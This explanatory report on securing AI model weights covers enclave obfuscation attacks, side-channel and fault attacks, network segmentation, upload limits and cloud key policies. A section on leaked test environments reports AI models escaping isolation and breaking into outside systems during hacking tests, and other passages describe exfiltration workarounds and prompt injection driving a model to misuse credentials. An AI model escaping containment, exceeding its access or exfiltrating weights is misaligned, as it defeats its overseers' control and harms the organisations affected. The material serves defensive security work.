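Other designs, especially those for language models, disguise the large weight matrices before sending them to the accelerator. The accelerator multiplies the input X by the disguised weights, and the enclave uses a secret it holds to convert the result into what the true weights W would have given.

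Adding a completely random matrix R to W would hide the weights well, but to undo it the enclave would have to compute XR, which takes as much work as computing XW. Designers therefore use changes that take less computation to undo, such as shuffling the columns of the matrix, multiplying each column by a secret number, or adding a matrix with a simple structure.

These tricks leave traces because most private models are slightly adjusted copies of public ones. Suppose two columns of a public model are (3, 4, 1) and (4, −3, 1), and the private model's columns are nearly the same.

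| Stage | One exposed column | Another exposed column |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave shuffles the columns and doubles one | (4, −3, 1) | (6, 8, 2) |
| It also adds a different multiple of (0, 0, 1) to each | (4, −3, 51) | (6, 8, 32) |
| The attacker discards the third number | (4, −3) | (6, 8) |

Shuffling and scaling alone fail because (6, 8, 2) points in the same direction as (3, 4, 1). In 2025, an attack called ArrowMatch used this to match disguised columns with public ones. The same researchers then proposed ArrowCloak, a defence that adds a different multiple of one secret direction to each column, as in the second row. Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026. Because every column contains the same secret direction, a standard matrix calculation reveals it, and the attacker can remove it from both models before comparing them.

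The attack recovered between 99.92 and 100 percent of the hidden column order on six combinations of model and task. The three reconstructed classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. The attack needed only the public model and the disguised weights, and made no queries to the victim.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it would require solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues found that this argument goes in the wrong direction. The designers rewrote ArrowCloak's weights to look like such a problem, but a proof would have to show that any method of breaking ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

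Using more secret directions helps somewhat. With 64, the stolen copy of a language model still agreed with the original on 95.5 percent of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48 percent, no better than chance on a test with two possible answers. But the attack still recovered 99.98 percent of the column order, and each extra direction adds computation in the enclave.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) showed that several published obfuscation schemes are combinations of the same four operations: shuffling, scaling, changing a few entries, and adding a simply structured matrix. One attack defeated five schemes and a combination of all four operations. The stolen copies averaged about 90 percent accuracy across ten combinations of model and task, compared with 91 percent for direct access to the weights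 and 63 percent for a public model trained on the same small amount of data.

For security, these systems regularly change how they obfuscate the model's weights. In this attack, the changes help the attacker, who compares four differently obfuscated copies of the same weights to work out what they have in common.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns and rows together. It brought the stolen copies down to 62 percent on average. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they claim no general security. ArrowCloak also held up well against the attack its inventors designed it to resist.

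The Python prototype is also slow. It took 903 milliseconds to run one block of the small language model BERT, of which the GPU's arithmetic took about 5 milliseconds. The rest was spent disguising data, moving it and undoing the disguise. BERT has 12 blocks, so at this rate a passage of 768 tokens would take about 11 seconds. A polished implementation would be faster, but the enclave would remain the bottleneck.

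Split designs also have to check that an untrusted accelerator returns correct answers. Some mix in test inputs whose results the enclave already knows. To save time, the enclave builds each test from ten stored vectors. Saini and colleagues, who had also exploited reused secrets to recover disguised weights, found that these tests all lie in one small subspace. An attacker who has identified that subspace can answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

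A developer should therefore treat any weights outside the enclave as published, however well a scheme disguises them. To protect a model, the developer can either keep private training away from the exposed part, as TEESlice does, or use a model small enough to run entirely inside the enclave.

### Reading a model from its radiation

Even a model that never leaves protected memory has to run on a physical chip. A circuit's power use depends on how many bits change from 0 to 1 or back, and the changing current gives off a weak electromagnetic signal. Researchers can use that signal to recover weights:

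1. They run the model on many known inputs and record the radiation each time.
2. They pick one weight and list its possible values. An 8-bit weight has 256.
3. For each value, they calculate how many bits would have changed in each run.
4. The value whose predictions match the recordings best is probably the right one.

In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights of image-recognition networks this way from an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small GPU board for robots and cameras. The attack took about 15 million recordings over ten days, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), and the attacker needed to know the model's architecture.

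Modern models use a GPU's specialised matrix units, which do many calculations at once, making each one harder to pick out. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues exploited this parallelism on a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. Thirty-two threads work on the same weights at the same moment, so the researchers predicted their combined signal instead of the signal of one thread. They also set most of the inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single weight. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network, with 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average. Combining several moments from each recording reduced this to about 10,000 for one weight.

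Extracting a whole language model would be much harder than extracting 288 weights. For Llama 3.2 1B on a desktop RTX 4090, by one estimate, an attacker might have to consider up to 2^44 combinations (about 18 trillion) for each of the model's more than one billion weights. But an attacker may not need all of them, because many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, and only those extra weights are secret.

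The same researchers detected leakage from the RTX 4090 at one metre, through glass. Detecting that a signal varies with a computation is much easier than reading weights from it, but the result means an attacker may not always have to open the case.

Other attacks recover a model's design or its input. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues recovered the settings of each layer, such as its type and size, from Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, with 99.91 percent accuracy. They did not recover the weights, but an attacker who knows the architecture can train a substitute on the device's answers much more easily. The team tested the attack on well-known image networks, including ResNet-50, and reported its findings to Google, according to NC State. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used radiation from an Edge TPU to recover the user's input,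 which matters if the input is a face or a medical scan.

Engineers can make such attacks harder by splitting each secret number into random parts and computing on the parts separately, though this takes extra computation. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about adding protection against these leaks to Edge TPUs.

### Disturbing the chip

An attacker can also cause errors with a brief drop in voltage, an irregular clock pulse, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. Voltage drops are the cheapest method, and *BarkBeetle* (2025) uses them to steal decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

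*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) summarises earlier laser experiments on microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances. A laser aimed at the memory while the chip loads a model can force a chosen bit to 1. An attacker can then infer the bit's original value from whether the model's answers change, as with the secret fuses of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, so the method can also extract weights.

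Faults can also make a model give wrong answers without altering the stored file, so a signature check at start-up won't detect them. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) distinguishes attacks that produce any wrong answer from those that produce one the attacker has chosen. Most targets so far have been small. One laser attack on an Arduino board needed five to 15 faults to change an answer, and it was less effective on networks with more neurons. A thief trying to defeat a wall-mounted security camera would usually find it easier to cover the lens. Fault attacks are a more serious concern when an attacker wants a device to work normally except in one situation.

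### Servers on a customer's premises

A server in a customer's building, unlike a phone, can have a confidential GPU, so the vendor can require attestation before releasing the decryption key for the weights. Cheaper servers with desktop or workstation cards don't support this. The customer can still tap the memory bus, so attestation protects the vendor better against curious staff and intruders than against a determined owner.

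The customer also takes on work that a cloud provider used to do. According to Microsoft, three parties need evidence from the same machine: the model's publisher, to protect its weights; the customer, to limit what the model can do; and the company that assembles the system, to know where its parts came from. Approved updates should arrive through a trusted build system, so that a technician's change on site shows up as a changed measurement instead of becoming the new baseline unnoticed.

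A local model may also control machinery. In a factory, the server that holds the weights may also hold the customer's data and the credentials for a robot arm, and a planted instruction in a document could lead the model to misuse them. An enclave does not prevent this, because the model is using access it legitimately has. Microsoft recommends putting ordinary software with fixed rules between the model and the equipment. The software checks each action the model proposes against a list of permitted actions, limits how often it can run, and supplies the credential only if the action passes. A dangerous or irreversible action should require separate approval or a physical safety mechanism.

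### When nobody can revoke the key

A key service can cut off a connected device within hours by not renewing the lease on its keys. An offline device keeps its keys until the lease expires. For example, if a delivery robot renews a seven-day lease at noon on Monday and is stolen at noon on Tuesday, a thief who keeps it offline has working keys for six more days, even if the owner reports the theft at once.

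| Time | Key service | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, noon | Grants a lease until next Monday | Works normally |
| Tuesday, noon | Cancels the robot's right to renew | Stolen, with valid keys |
| Wednesday to Sunday | Would refuse any request | Stays offline and can still run the model and open its stored data |
| Next Monday, noon | Would refuse any request | Its protected software erases the keys |

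The thief can use the keys for six more days, until the lease expires, and the owner cannot shorten that time. A one-day lease would have expired at the moment of the theft, but it would also stop a robot that spends three days in a mine without a signal. The lease has to last at least as long as the longest normal period offline, and a thief who takes the device just after a renewal can use the keys for the full lease.

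Like any device with a time-limited lease, the robot needs a clock that the thief can't turn back to enforce the seven-day limit. Alternatively, the lease could allow 20,000 requests, tracked by a hardware counter that can only go up.

A lease limits a thief more than a buyer. *BarraCUDA* used ten days of recordings, more than a thief could collect in the six days left on the robot's lease. Someone who bought the robot legally can keep renewing the lease as long as the robot passes the checks, and can record its electromagnetic radiation the whole time.

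An offline device also doesn't receive security notices. If the vendor withdraws a software version because of a flaw, the device keeps running that version until it reconnects. Microsoft advises postponing risky operations if the hardware can't protect them.

Because revocation is slow, the designer should limit the data an attacker can get from the robot. The robot can send its camera footage to the company and delete its own copy. Alternatively, it can encrypt the footage with a public key while the company keeps the private key, so the robot can't decrypt its own recordings. A robot can't rely on its owner's passcode to unlock its data, as a phone can, because nobody is there to type it in.

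### When the weights are public

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so hiding its weights on a device is pointless. The maker can leave them outside the enclave and use the accelerator's full speed. The user's prompts, the answers and any private adaptation still need protection, and so does the integrity of the model file.

Integrity is easier to protect, because the device can check the model file's hash. Verified boot has to protect the checking software, or someone who takes a laptop for an hour could replace both the model and the check.

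Protecting the data is harder, partly because the weights are public. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and placed a small probe beneath its processor. They recorded the last step in producing each word, in which the model multiplies its hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers, by a large table to score every word in its vocabulary.

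An image-recognition network trained on these recordings identified with 97.2 percent accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV", the model was producing. In a more flexible attack, the researchers estimated the hidden state from the radiation and multiplied it by the table themselves, which was possible only because the table is public. For the 50 words used in training, this method chose the right entry out of 128,256 in 94.3 percent of recordings. For words not used in training, the right entry was among its first 100 guesses 67 percent of the time.

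The hidden state also reflects everything the model has read. Because anyone can run Llama, the researchers generated 2.7 million pairs of prompts and hidden states in software, without physical measurements, and trained a second model to reconstruct the prompts from the hidden states. From the radiation, it recovered the general meaning of a user's prompt but not the exact words.

The researchers made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed, using a signal from the board to line up their recordings, and making the model output a chosen word at a known position. They also collected 2,415 recordings of each word on a reference device. The attack itself needs only the probe and no access to the victim's software, but someone has to place the probe right next to the chip. That is unlikely with a phone in a pocket but more plausible with a medical terminal in a waiting room, where a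 locked metal case and regular inspection would probably protect patients better than encrypting the model file.

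## Network segmentation and limits on outgoing data

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and blocks all traffic between them except the kinds that the operator has listed. This limits how far an intruder can get in a data centre, where thousands of machines exchange data constantly. An intruder who takes over the least important machine will try to reach the ones that hold the model weights.

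A perimeter firewall filters traffic only at the border between an organisation's network and the internet, so it can't block traffic between machines inside the network. Under zero trust, a machine's location on the network doesn't entitle it to access anything. Every request must carry proof of who is making it and permission for that particular action.

Suppose a company has a staff wiki and a store of model checkpoints on its internal network, and an attacker takes over the wiki's server.

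| Arrangement | What the attacker can try next |
|---|---|
| Perimeter firewall only | Connect straight to the checkpoint store, which accepts internal machines |
| Segmentation | Look for a rule that lets the wiki's zone reach the store's zone |
| Zero trust | Contact the store, which rejects any request without a credential for reading checkpoints |
| Segmentation and zero trust | Find both a permitted path and a valid credential |

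Guo and Tomlinson write that firewalls are often inadequate against insiders, stolen credentials and supply chain attacks, and they recommend zero trust. They go too far in saying that zero trust prevents theft of the model even after an attacker compromises one component. An inference server has to read the weights, so an intruder who controls that server can request them under the server's own identity and pass every check.

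Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April 2026 and used both approaches. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

### Four zones and what crosses between them

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published in July 2026, adapts a four-zone layout from scientific supercomputers.

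| Zone | What is in it | What has to cross its border |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login services, an AI gateway for customers' requests, data transfer nodes | Requests and answers, and datasets arriving from or leaving for other organisations |
| Management | Job scheduling, identity management, network settings, monitoring | Administrators' commands, settings for the other zones, and logs coming back |
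| Computing | Servers with accelerators | Requests from the gateway, jobs from the scheduler, data and weights from storage |
| Data storage | Training data, checkpoints, finished models, databases | Reads and writes by the computing servers, and bulk transfers through the data transfer nodes |

The draft is groundwork for later guidelines, so it describes what each zone does and leaves the exact rules to the operator. A sensible starting rule is that connections from the internet end in the access zone. A customer's question arrives at the AI gateway, which identifies the customer, filters the content, counts the tokens and passes the question to an inference server. The answer returns through the gateway, which logs it. The customer has no direct connection to the server, which never opens connections to the internet itself. If an attacker takes over the server through a malicious input,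 the gateway is their main route for sending data out.

Isolation is harder to maintain when a model looks up a company's live documents or an agent browses the web, because both need a path outwards that an intruder can also use. The gateway may also have to sit inside the computing zone when agents call models there. Data transfer nodes are another weak point because they are built to move large files quickly. Guo and Tomlinson call monitoring and logging essential on these nodes, and suggest that high-security sites also limit transfer rates at their entry and exit gateways. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

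### Why the GPU network is hard to inspect

A large training run splits one model across many accelerators, which must exchange results at every step. NVLink carries this traffic within a rack. Between racks, operators use InfiniBand or a form of Ethernet, both with remote direct memory access (RDMA). RDMA lets one machine write into another's memory without involving the other machine's processor.

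In an ordinary transfer, the receiving computer's operating system takes each packet from the network card, applies its firewall rules, and copies the contents to the right program. RDMA skips this:

1. The receiving program registers a region of its memory with the network card.
2. It gives its partner a key for that region.
3. The partner sends data labelled with the key, and the receiving card writes the data straight into the region.

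The operating system helps set up transfers between accelerators but doesn't handle the data, so its firewall and logs miss them. A separate inspection device on the cable would have to keep up with sudden bursts across tens of thousands of accelerators, and any delay would hold up the whole run. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires encrypted links between accelerators, which would also stop such a device from reading the data.

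The practical approach is to treat the whole GPU network as one zone, give it to one customer or job at a time, and put the checks at its edges. With this design, an intruder on one server may be able to reach memory that the job has opened on the others. The Foundation for American Innovation advises operators to start from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and document where GPU networks and management networks need additional measures.

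### The management network

Each server's baseboard management controller, which can rewrite the server's firmware, connects to the management zone over a separate "out-of-band" network. That network needs the strictest separation because it reaches every server at a level beneath the operating system and leads to the zone that sets the rules for all the others and collects the logs. An intruder in the management zone could open a path from storage to the internet and then delete the record of it.

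A management network also gives data another way to leave the building. Model weights sent out through a management controller's network port would bypass the gateway where the operator counts and limits outgoing data. The management network should therefore have no route to the internet or to any network that customers' programs can use. Only a few administrators' machines should be able to reach it, and the controllers shouldn't be able to reach each other.

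### Training across several sites

One site may not have enough power or cooling for the largest training runs, so companies spread those runs across several sites. Microsoft, for example, connects data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables. Traffic that used to stay in one building now crosses long cables that outsiders can reach. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept this traffic or place themselves between the sites.

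Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on every such connection, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. They list as an open question whether even this can protect a long-distance link from a state attacker. A device that blocks all traffic when it fails keeps the data secret but stops the run, and they leave open how to provide backups for it.

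Training a model across several sites can also make theft of its weights harder to spot, because the sites legitimately send each other enormous amounts of data all day.

### Test environments that leaked

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to have no access to it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case, the break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 July. The company was testing how well its models could hack and ran them with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

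Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, also from hacking tests with reduced safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic says its AI model hacked three companies*, the main difference is that OpenAI's models exploited vulnerabilities to escape, whereas Anthropic's did not have to. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake, and Claude models used it to enter real organisations' systems. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that this happened in a handful of 141,006 test runs. The earliest breaches dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check.

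The OpenAI case shows that a sealed zone can leak through infrastructure it shares with the rest of the company. The kind of failure in Anthropic's case is probably more common, because a wrong setting is hard to notice until someone tests it. It should have been easy to detect, since any internet traffic from a zone that is supposed to have none is a warning. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It now asks evaluators to block all outside connections from a test environment except to the model itself, to verify this before every evaluation, and to run a monitor that can end the test.

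Confinement matters for the machines that hold a model's weights, because they can answer requests without opening connections of their own. Semafor considers confinement irrelevant for most commercial AI, which is connected to the internet anyway, and that is fair for agents that customers use to browse or send email.

### How long a theft would take

Network zones leak, so a designer can also limit the damage by capping how fast data leaves. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that model weights are so large that a simple upload limit might stop a thief who controls every inference server from stealing them, while the service keeps answering customers.

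The calculation is short:

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 8 trillion bits. The last column of the table shows how much ordinary text the same connection could carry, at four bytes per token and ignoring overhead.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy the weights | Tokens per second at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second, one fast port in a GPU cluster | 20 seconds | 12.5 billion |
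| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | 31 million |
| 100 megabits | 22 hours | 3.1 million |
| 10 megabits | 9.3 days | 310,000 |
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 31,000 |
| 100 kilobits | 2.5 years | 3,100 |

A service limited to 1 megabit per second of outgoing data could still send answers to about 600 people at once, at 50 tokens per second each, which may be enough for a company's internal research model.

A limit on outgoing data gives a very large public service less protection. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 terabytes of text, four times the size of the weights, so a limit set at normal traffic would let a thief copy the weights in six hours. Splitting the service among 100 sites with separate limits would raise the time to 25 days for an intruder in any one site, but an intruder in all 100 could copy a different part from each and still finish in six hours.

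A limit on the outgoing data rate works best together with detection, because an intruder can take no more than the rate multiplied by the time before someone notices. At 1 megabit per second, an intruder caught after 30 days has at most 324 gigabytes, about a third of the weights. The limit should run on separate hardware, since an intruder who controls a server can switch off any limit that runs on it.

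### The Weight Enclave in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues build their draft for SL5, the level aimed at the most capable states, around such a limit. They propose an SL5 Network with no connection to outside networks, and within it one or more Weight Enclaves. A Weight Enclave is a network zone in a single facility, and it isn't an enclave in the hardware sense, although the draft also requires hardware isolation for the accelerators inside it. The main rules are:

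- Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong inside, such as those for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into the model's internals.
- These systems run only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature.
- Hardware caps the rate of outgoing data, low enough to make stealing the weights infeasible "within acceptable time scales".
- Two Weight Enclaves can't connect directly over a network, and any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media.

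The cap depends on the draft's stated assumption that the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where that isn't true, the operator needs other controls. To keep outputs small, an operator could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, send only summaries of results, or send a plan for an experiment that a less capable model outside carries out. Systems that need a lot of data can move inside the Weight Enclave, but each one adds software near the weights that could contain a flaw.

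The assumption suits the draft's primary use case, an AI company whose models do much of its research, much better than it suits a public chat service. The SL5 Network has no public users, so it doesn't have to send out a trillion tokens a day.

The draft gives no figure for the cap and does not specify whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The rule on physical media could make training across several sites infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues suggest only one workaround, exchanging updates once a day on physical drives, and they call it speculative.

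### Anthropic's limits since 2025

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in its safety policy. The limits, which Anthropic described as preliminary, slow the flow of data out of environments that hold model weights. Security systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

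In its full ASL-3 report, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data more experimental than most of its other controls, which followed established practice. Setting the limits had already helped by making staff find out which data was leaving and why. Anthropic also described them as a step towards networks with no outside connection, in case those became necessary.

The limits were still in place in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on rud.is. Anthropic listed them among ten controls that protect weights, but it redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the limits are as low as the company hoped in 2025. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a thief who knew the threshold could stay just under it.

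In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years. By its October update, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Most of the work on the prototype went into measuring how much isolation would reduce productivity, and the company did not focus on equally strong physical security. The update is good evidence that Anthropic now takes isolation seriously, but it doesn't show that its leading models run in isolated environments.

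### Ways around the limit

A thief who controls a server can compress the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight cuts the transfer time at 1 megabit per second from 93 days to 46, and two bits would cut it to 23. The model performs worse with fewer bits per weight, but a thief may accept that. The designer should therefore set the limit on outgoing data according to the smallest copy worth stealing.

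A small model with 8 billion one-byte weights takes 18 hours to copy at 1 megabit per second. Making the copy take 93 days would require a limit of 8 kilobits per second, enough to send answers to about five people. Bandwidth limits therefore do little to protect models small enough to run on a phone.

Key services make it safe to keep encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, but a thief could copy the encrypted file at full speed and take only the key out through the bandwidth-limited exit. A 32-byte key would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second limit in about a quarter of a millisecond. The limit therefore has to cover every place that holds even an encrypted copy, unless the key never leaves hardware that the thief can't read.

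Logs, monitoring data, backups and requests for software updates all carry data out, so the operator has to limit the total. Five exits that each allow 1 megabit per second would let the trillion-weight model out in 19 days. A thief could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. These would still count toward the total, but they would look normal to anyone watching for unusual use. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that such limits measure only the amount and rate of communication, whereas a network tap can also collect the content. A tap could help find hidden data, but it would also collect customers' private conversations.

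The most capable attackers RAND describes can also spend several years on one operation, so 93 days is not long for them. Making the theft take two years would require a limit of about 127 kilobits per second, or roughly 4,000 tokens per second. However, the model would be two years old by the time the thief had all of it.

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying model weights out on a memory card, which can hold a terabyte and be smaller than a fingernail. The draft SL5 standard adds to this risk by sending large transfers out on physical media, which gives people a legitimate reason to leave the building with drives. Encryption helps if the courier can't access the key. Thiergart and colleagues also ban wireless devices from the protected areas and require two people to be present. Anthropic's ASL-3 controls require an employee who needs the weights to give a reason and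 get a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time. Two employees working together could still defeat these rules, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to rule this out.

### Copying a model through its answers

In model distillation, an attacker sends a model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The attacker needs only the service's normal outputs, not access to the weights.

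Limits on outgoing data cannot prevent distillation attacks without making the service unusable, because the attacks need so little data. According to rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack partly by its volume, roughly 10,000 transcripts or more. If each transcript were 5,000 tokens long, the whole set would come to 200 megabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection carries in 27 minutes.

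Distillation produces a different model that imitates the original, usually less well, so it is a smaller loss than theft of the weights. It can still be serious, and Anthropic's definition also requires that the copied transcripts bring a real improvement in areas such as hacking or biology. The company's main defence is to replace some of the model's intermediate text with summaries or paraphrases, so that an attacker learns less from each answer. Anthropic calls this "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it. Distillation is one of seven kinds of misuse that Anthropic (2026) reported disrupting between December 2025 and August 2026, and one case involved its most capable class of models.

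Guo and Tomlinson recommend that the gateway log every query and answer so that staff can look for patterns of large-scale copying. Limiting how much each customer can request also helps, but an attacker can spread requests over many accounts, and the provider then has to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

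## Cloud identities, permissions and key policies

A network rule controls which machines can exchange data, but it can't stop someone who uses a stolen login over a permitted path, because the requests look just like the owner's. In a cloud, almost everything an operator does, from reading a file to starting a server, is a request to the provider's software, which checks who is asking and what the rules allow. Someone who controls those identities and rules can often get a model's weights without attacking a chip or a network.

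### How a cloud decides a request

A request may come from a person, one of the cloud provider's own services, or a workload, meaning a program on a rented machine. People and programs usually act through a role, a named set of permissions that they take on for a limited time. The rules are written in documents called policies. An identity-based policy is attached to a person or role and lists what they may do. A resource-based policy is attached to a resource, such as a storage area or an encryption key, and lists who may use it.

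Providers differ in the details. On Amazon's cloud, according to AWS (2025), three rules settle most requests:

- If no policy allows the request, AWS refuses it.
- If a policy allows the request and none denies it, AWS normally grants it.
- If any policy denies the request, AWS refuses it, however many others allow it.

The exception to the first rule is the root user, the login that comes with the account, which starts with full access.

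Within one account, identity-based and resource-based policies add up, so permission from either is usually enough, as AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains. Other kinds of policy can only narrow the result. A permissions boundary sets the most that one identity can do, a session policy trims a role for a single use, and organisation-wide policies cap every account in a company. Roughly:

granted = (identity policy or resource policy allows it) and (every cap allows it) and (nothing denies it)

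The formula has exceptions. If a resource policy grants an action directly to a temporary session, the permission can apply even when a permissions boundary or session policy doesn't mention that action, so a company that relies on these limits should write them as explicit denials. Encryption keys also have stricter rules than most resources, because an identity-based policy can't grant access to a key unless the key's own policy allows it.

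Suppose a company keeps its encrypted weights in a bucket, which is a named storage area in the cloud, and uses the provider's key management service (KMS) for the wrapping key. In plain words, the policy on the bucket might be:

- The inference role may read files.
- The release role may add files.
- Deny every request from outside the company's private cloud network.

The policy on the key might be:

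- The inference role may decrypt, if the request includes an attestation report with the approved measurement.
- Key administrators may change the key's settings and its policy.

| Request | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The inference server reads the weights file | One allows | Granted |
| A researcher whose own policy doesn't mention the bucket reads the file | None | Refused |
| A thief uses the inference role's stolen credential from home to read the file | One allows, one denies | Refused |
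| The inference role asks the KMS to decrypt without a report | None, because the condition fails | Refused |
| A key administrator asks the KMS to decrypt | None | Refused |
| A key administrator rewrites the key's policy | One allows | Granted |

The last request makes the refusal above it nearly worthless, because the administrator can add a line that allows decryption and then ask again.

### Using a resource and changing its rules

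Cloud engineers distinguish the data plane from the control plane. The data plane handles requests that use a resource, such as reading a file, decrypting a key or sending a prompt to a model. The control plane is the set of administrative interfaces for creating and changing resources and permissions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that someone with control-plane access can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, including its security policy.

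A thief who steals a control-plane permission may be able to grant themselves new permissions, whereas a stolen data-plane permission allows only what it covers. Control-plane changes are also much rarer than data-plane operations, so staff can realistically review every one. An inference service may read its storage thousands of times a day, while the policy on its key might change once a month.

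### The edit that bypasses the enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the theft of an administrator's account to show the main weakness of a cloud provider's KMS. The attack needs no flaw in any product:

1. The attacker logs in as the administrator and finds the encrypted weights in storage.
2. The attacker finds out which wrapping key protects them.
3. The attacker edits that key's policy to let themselves decrypt, with no condition about an attestation report.
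4. The KMS unwraps the data key for the attacker, because the policy now allows it.
5. The attacker decrypts the weights on any computer.

The attacker bypassed the enclave by removing the only rule that required an attestation report, so perfect processors, current firmware and flawless attestation would not have stopped the attack. Anyone who may edit the key's policy can in effect read the weights, and the company should count every such person as having access to them. The attacker could get an administrator's login by deceiving or recruiting the administrator, infecting their computer, or finding a leaked token.

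AWS's *Default key policy* warns that key administrators can give themselves permissions that the policy doesn't list. Also, when a program creates a key without specifying a policy, AWS adds a single statement that gives the whole account control of the key. Anyone who can grant permissions in that account can then grant themselves use of it.

Amazon does this because, if a policy gave access to only one user and somebody deleted that user, the customer would have to ask AWS Support to recover the key. By default, KMS also checks that whoever creates a key can edit its policy later, as AWS explains in its advice on a common error message. These defaults protect customers from locking themselves out, which is more likely than theft for most data. For model weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars, theft may be the bigger worry.

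### Arrangements that stop it

The company can start by narrowing the statement that gives the account control of the key. AWS describes a version that covers only the root user and prevents ordinary account permissions from granting access to the key. An intruder then needs the root login or the login of a named key administrator. But an intruder who can change who may take on the key administrator's role can add themselves to it and then edit the key, so the company has to restrict that permission as well.

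An organisation-wide policy is stronger because it can stop everyone except one role from changing the key's policy, and an administrator inside the account can't override the denial by adding permissions. Only someone who controls the organisation's top-level account can remove the organisation-wide policy. That account should run no workloads and have very few users, since it becomes the main target for attackers.

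Another option is to keep the key in a separate account, where the people who manage servers and storage have no login. An intruder who takes over the main account can still copy the encrypted weights, but can't change the key's policy. They could still try to use the inference role, so the condition about the attestation report has to stay.

Two-person approval prevents theft by a single bribed or hacked administrator. One way to enforce it is to give only a small program permission to edit the key's policy, and have it apply a change only after two people confirm it. That program then needs as much protection as the key. Anthropic's rules already require a second person's approval when an employee needs access to weights. Such a rule must also cover the key's policy, or an employee could get around the rule by editing the policy.

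A company could go further and make the policy unchangeable. This would prevent the edit, but it would also prevent the company from approving new versions of its enclave, which have different measurements. Worse, the company couldn't withdraw approval from an old version with a known flaw. A policy that approves a signing key instead of a measurement would accept new versions, but old ones would stay approved. An unchangeable policy therefore suits a finished model on fixed software much better than a service that changes every week.

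| Arrangement | Who could still make the edit | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's default for keys that programs create | Anyone who can grant permissions in the account | None |
| Only named key administrators and the root user | Those people, and anyone who can take on their role | Somebody has to keep the list current |
| Organisation-wide denial with one exception | The excepted role, and whoever controls the top-level account | Changes have to go through another team |
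| Key in a separate account | Administrators of that account | Two accounts to run, with permissions set correctly in both |
| Two-person approval | Two people acting together, or an intruder in the approval program | Urgent fixes wait for a second person |
| Unchangeable policy | Nobody in the company | No new enclave versions and no withdrawal of old ones |

Moving the key management service (KMS) out of the provider's cloud also puts the key policy out of the intruder's reach, but the owner then has to build and protect the service.

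Weights that a state might want to steal justify combining the separate account, the organisation-wide denial and two-person approval. These measures mostly inconvenience the few people who change key policies. A small company with one cloud administrator can't use two-person approval, and would gain most from protecting that administrator's login.

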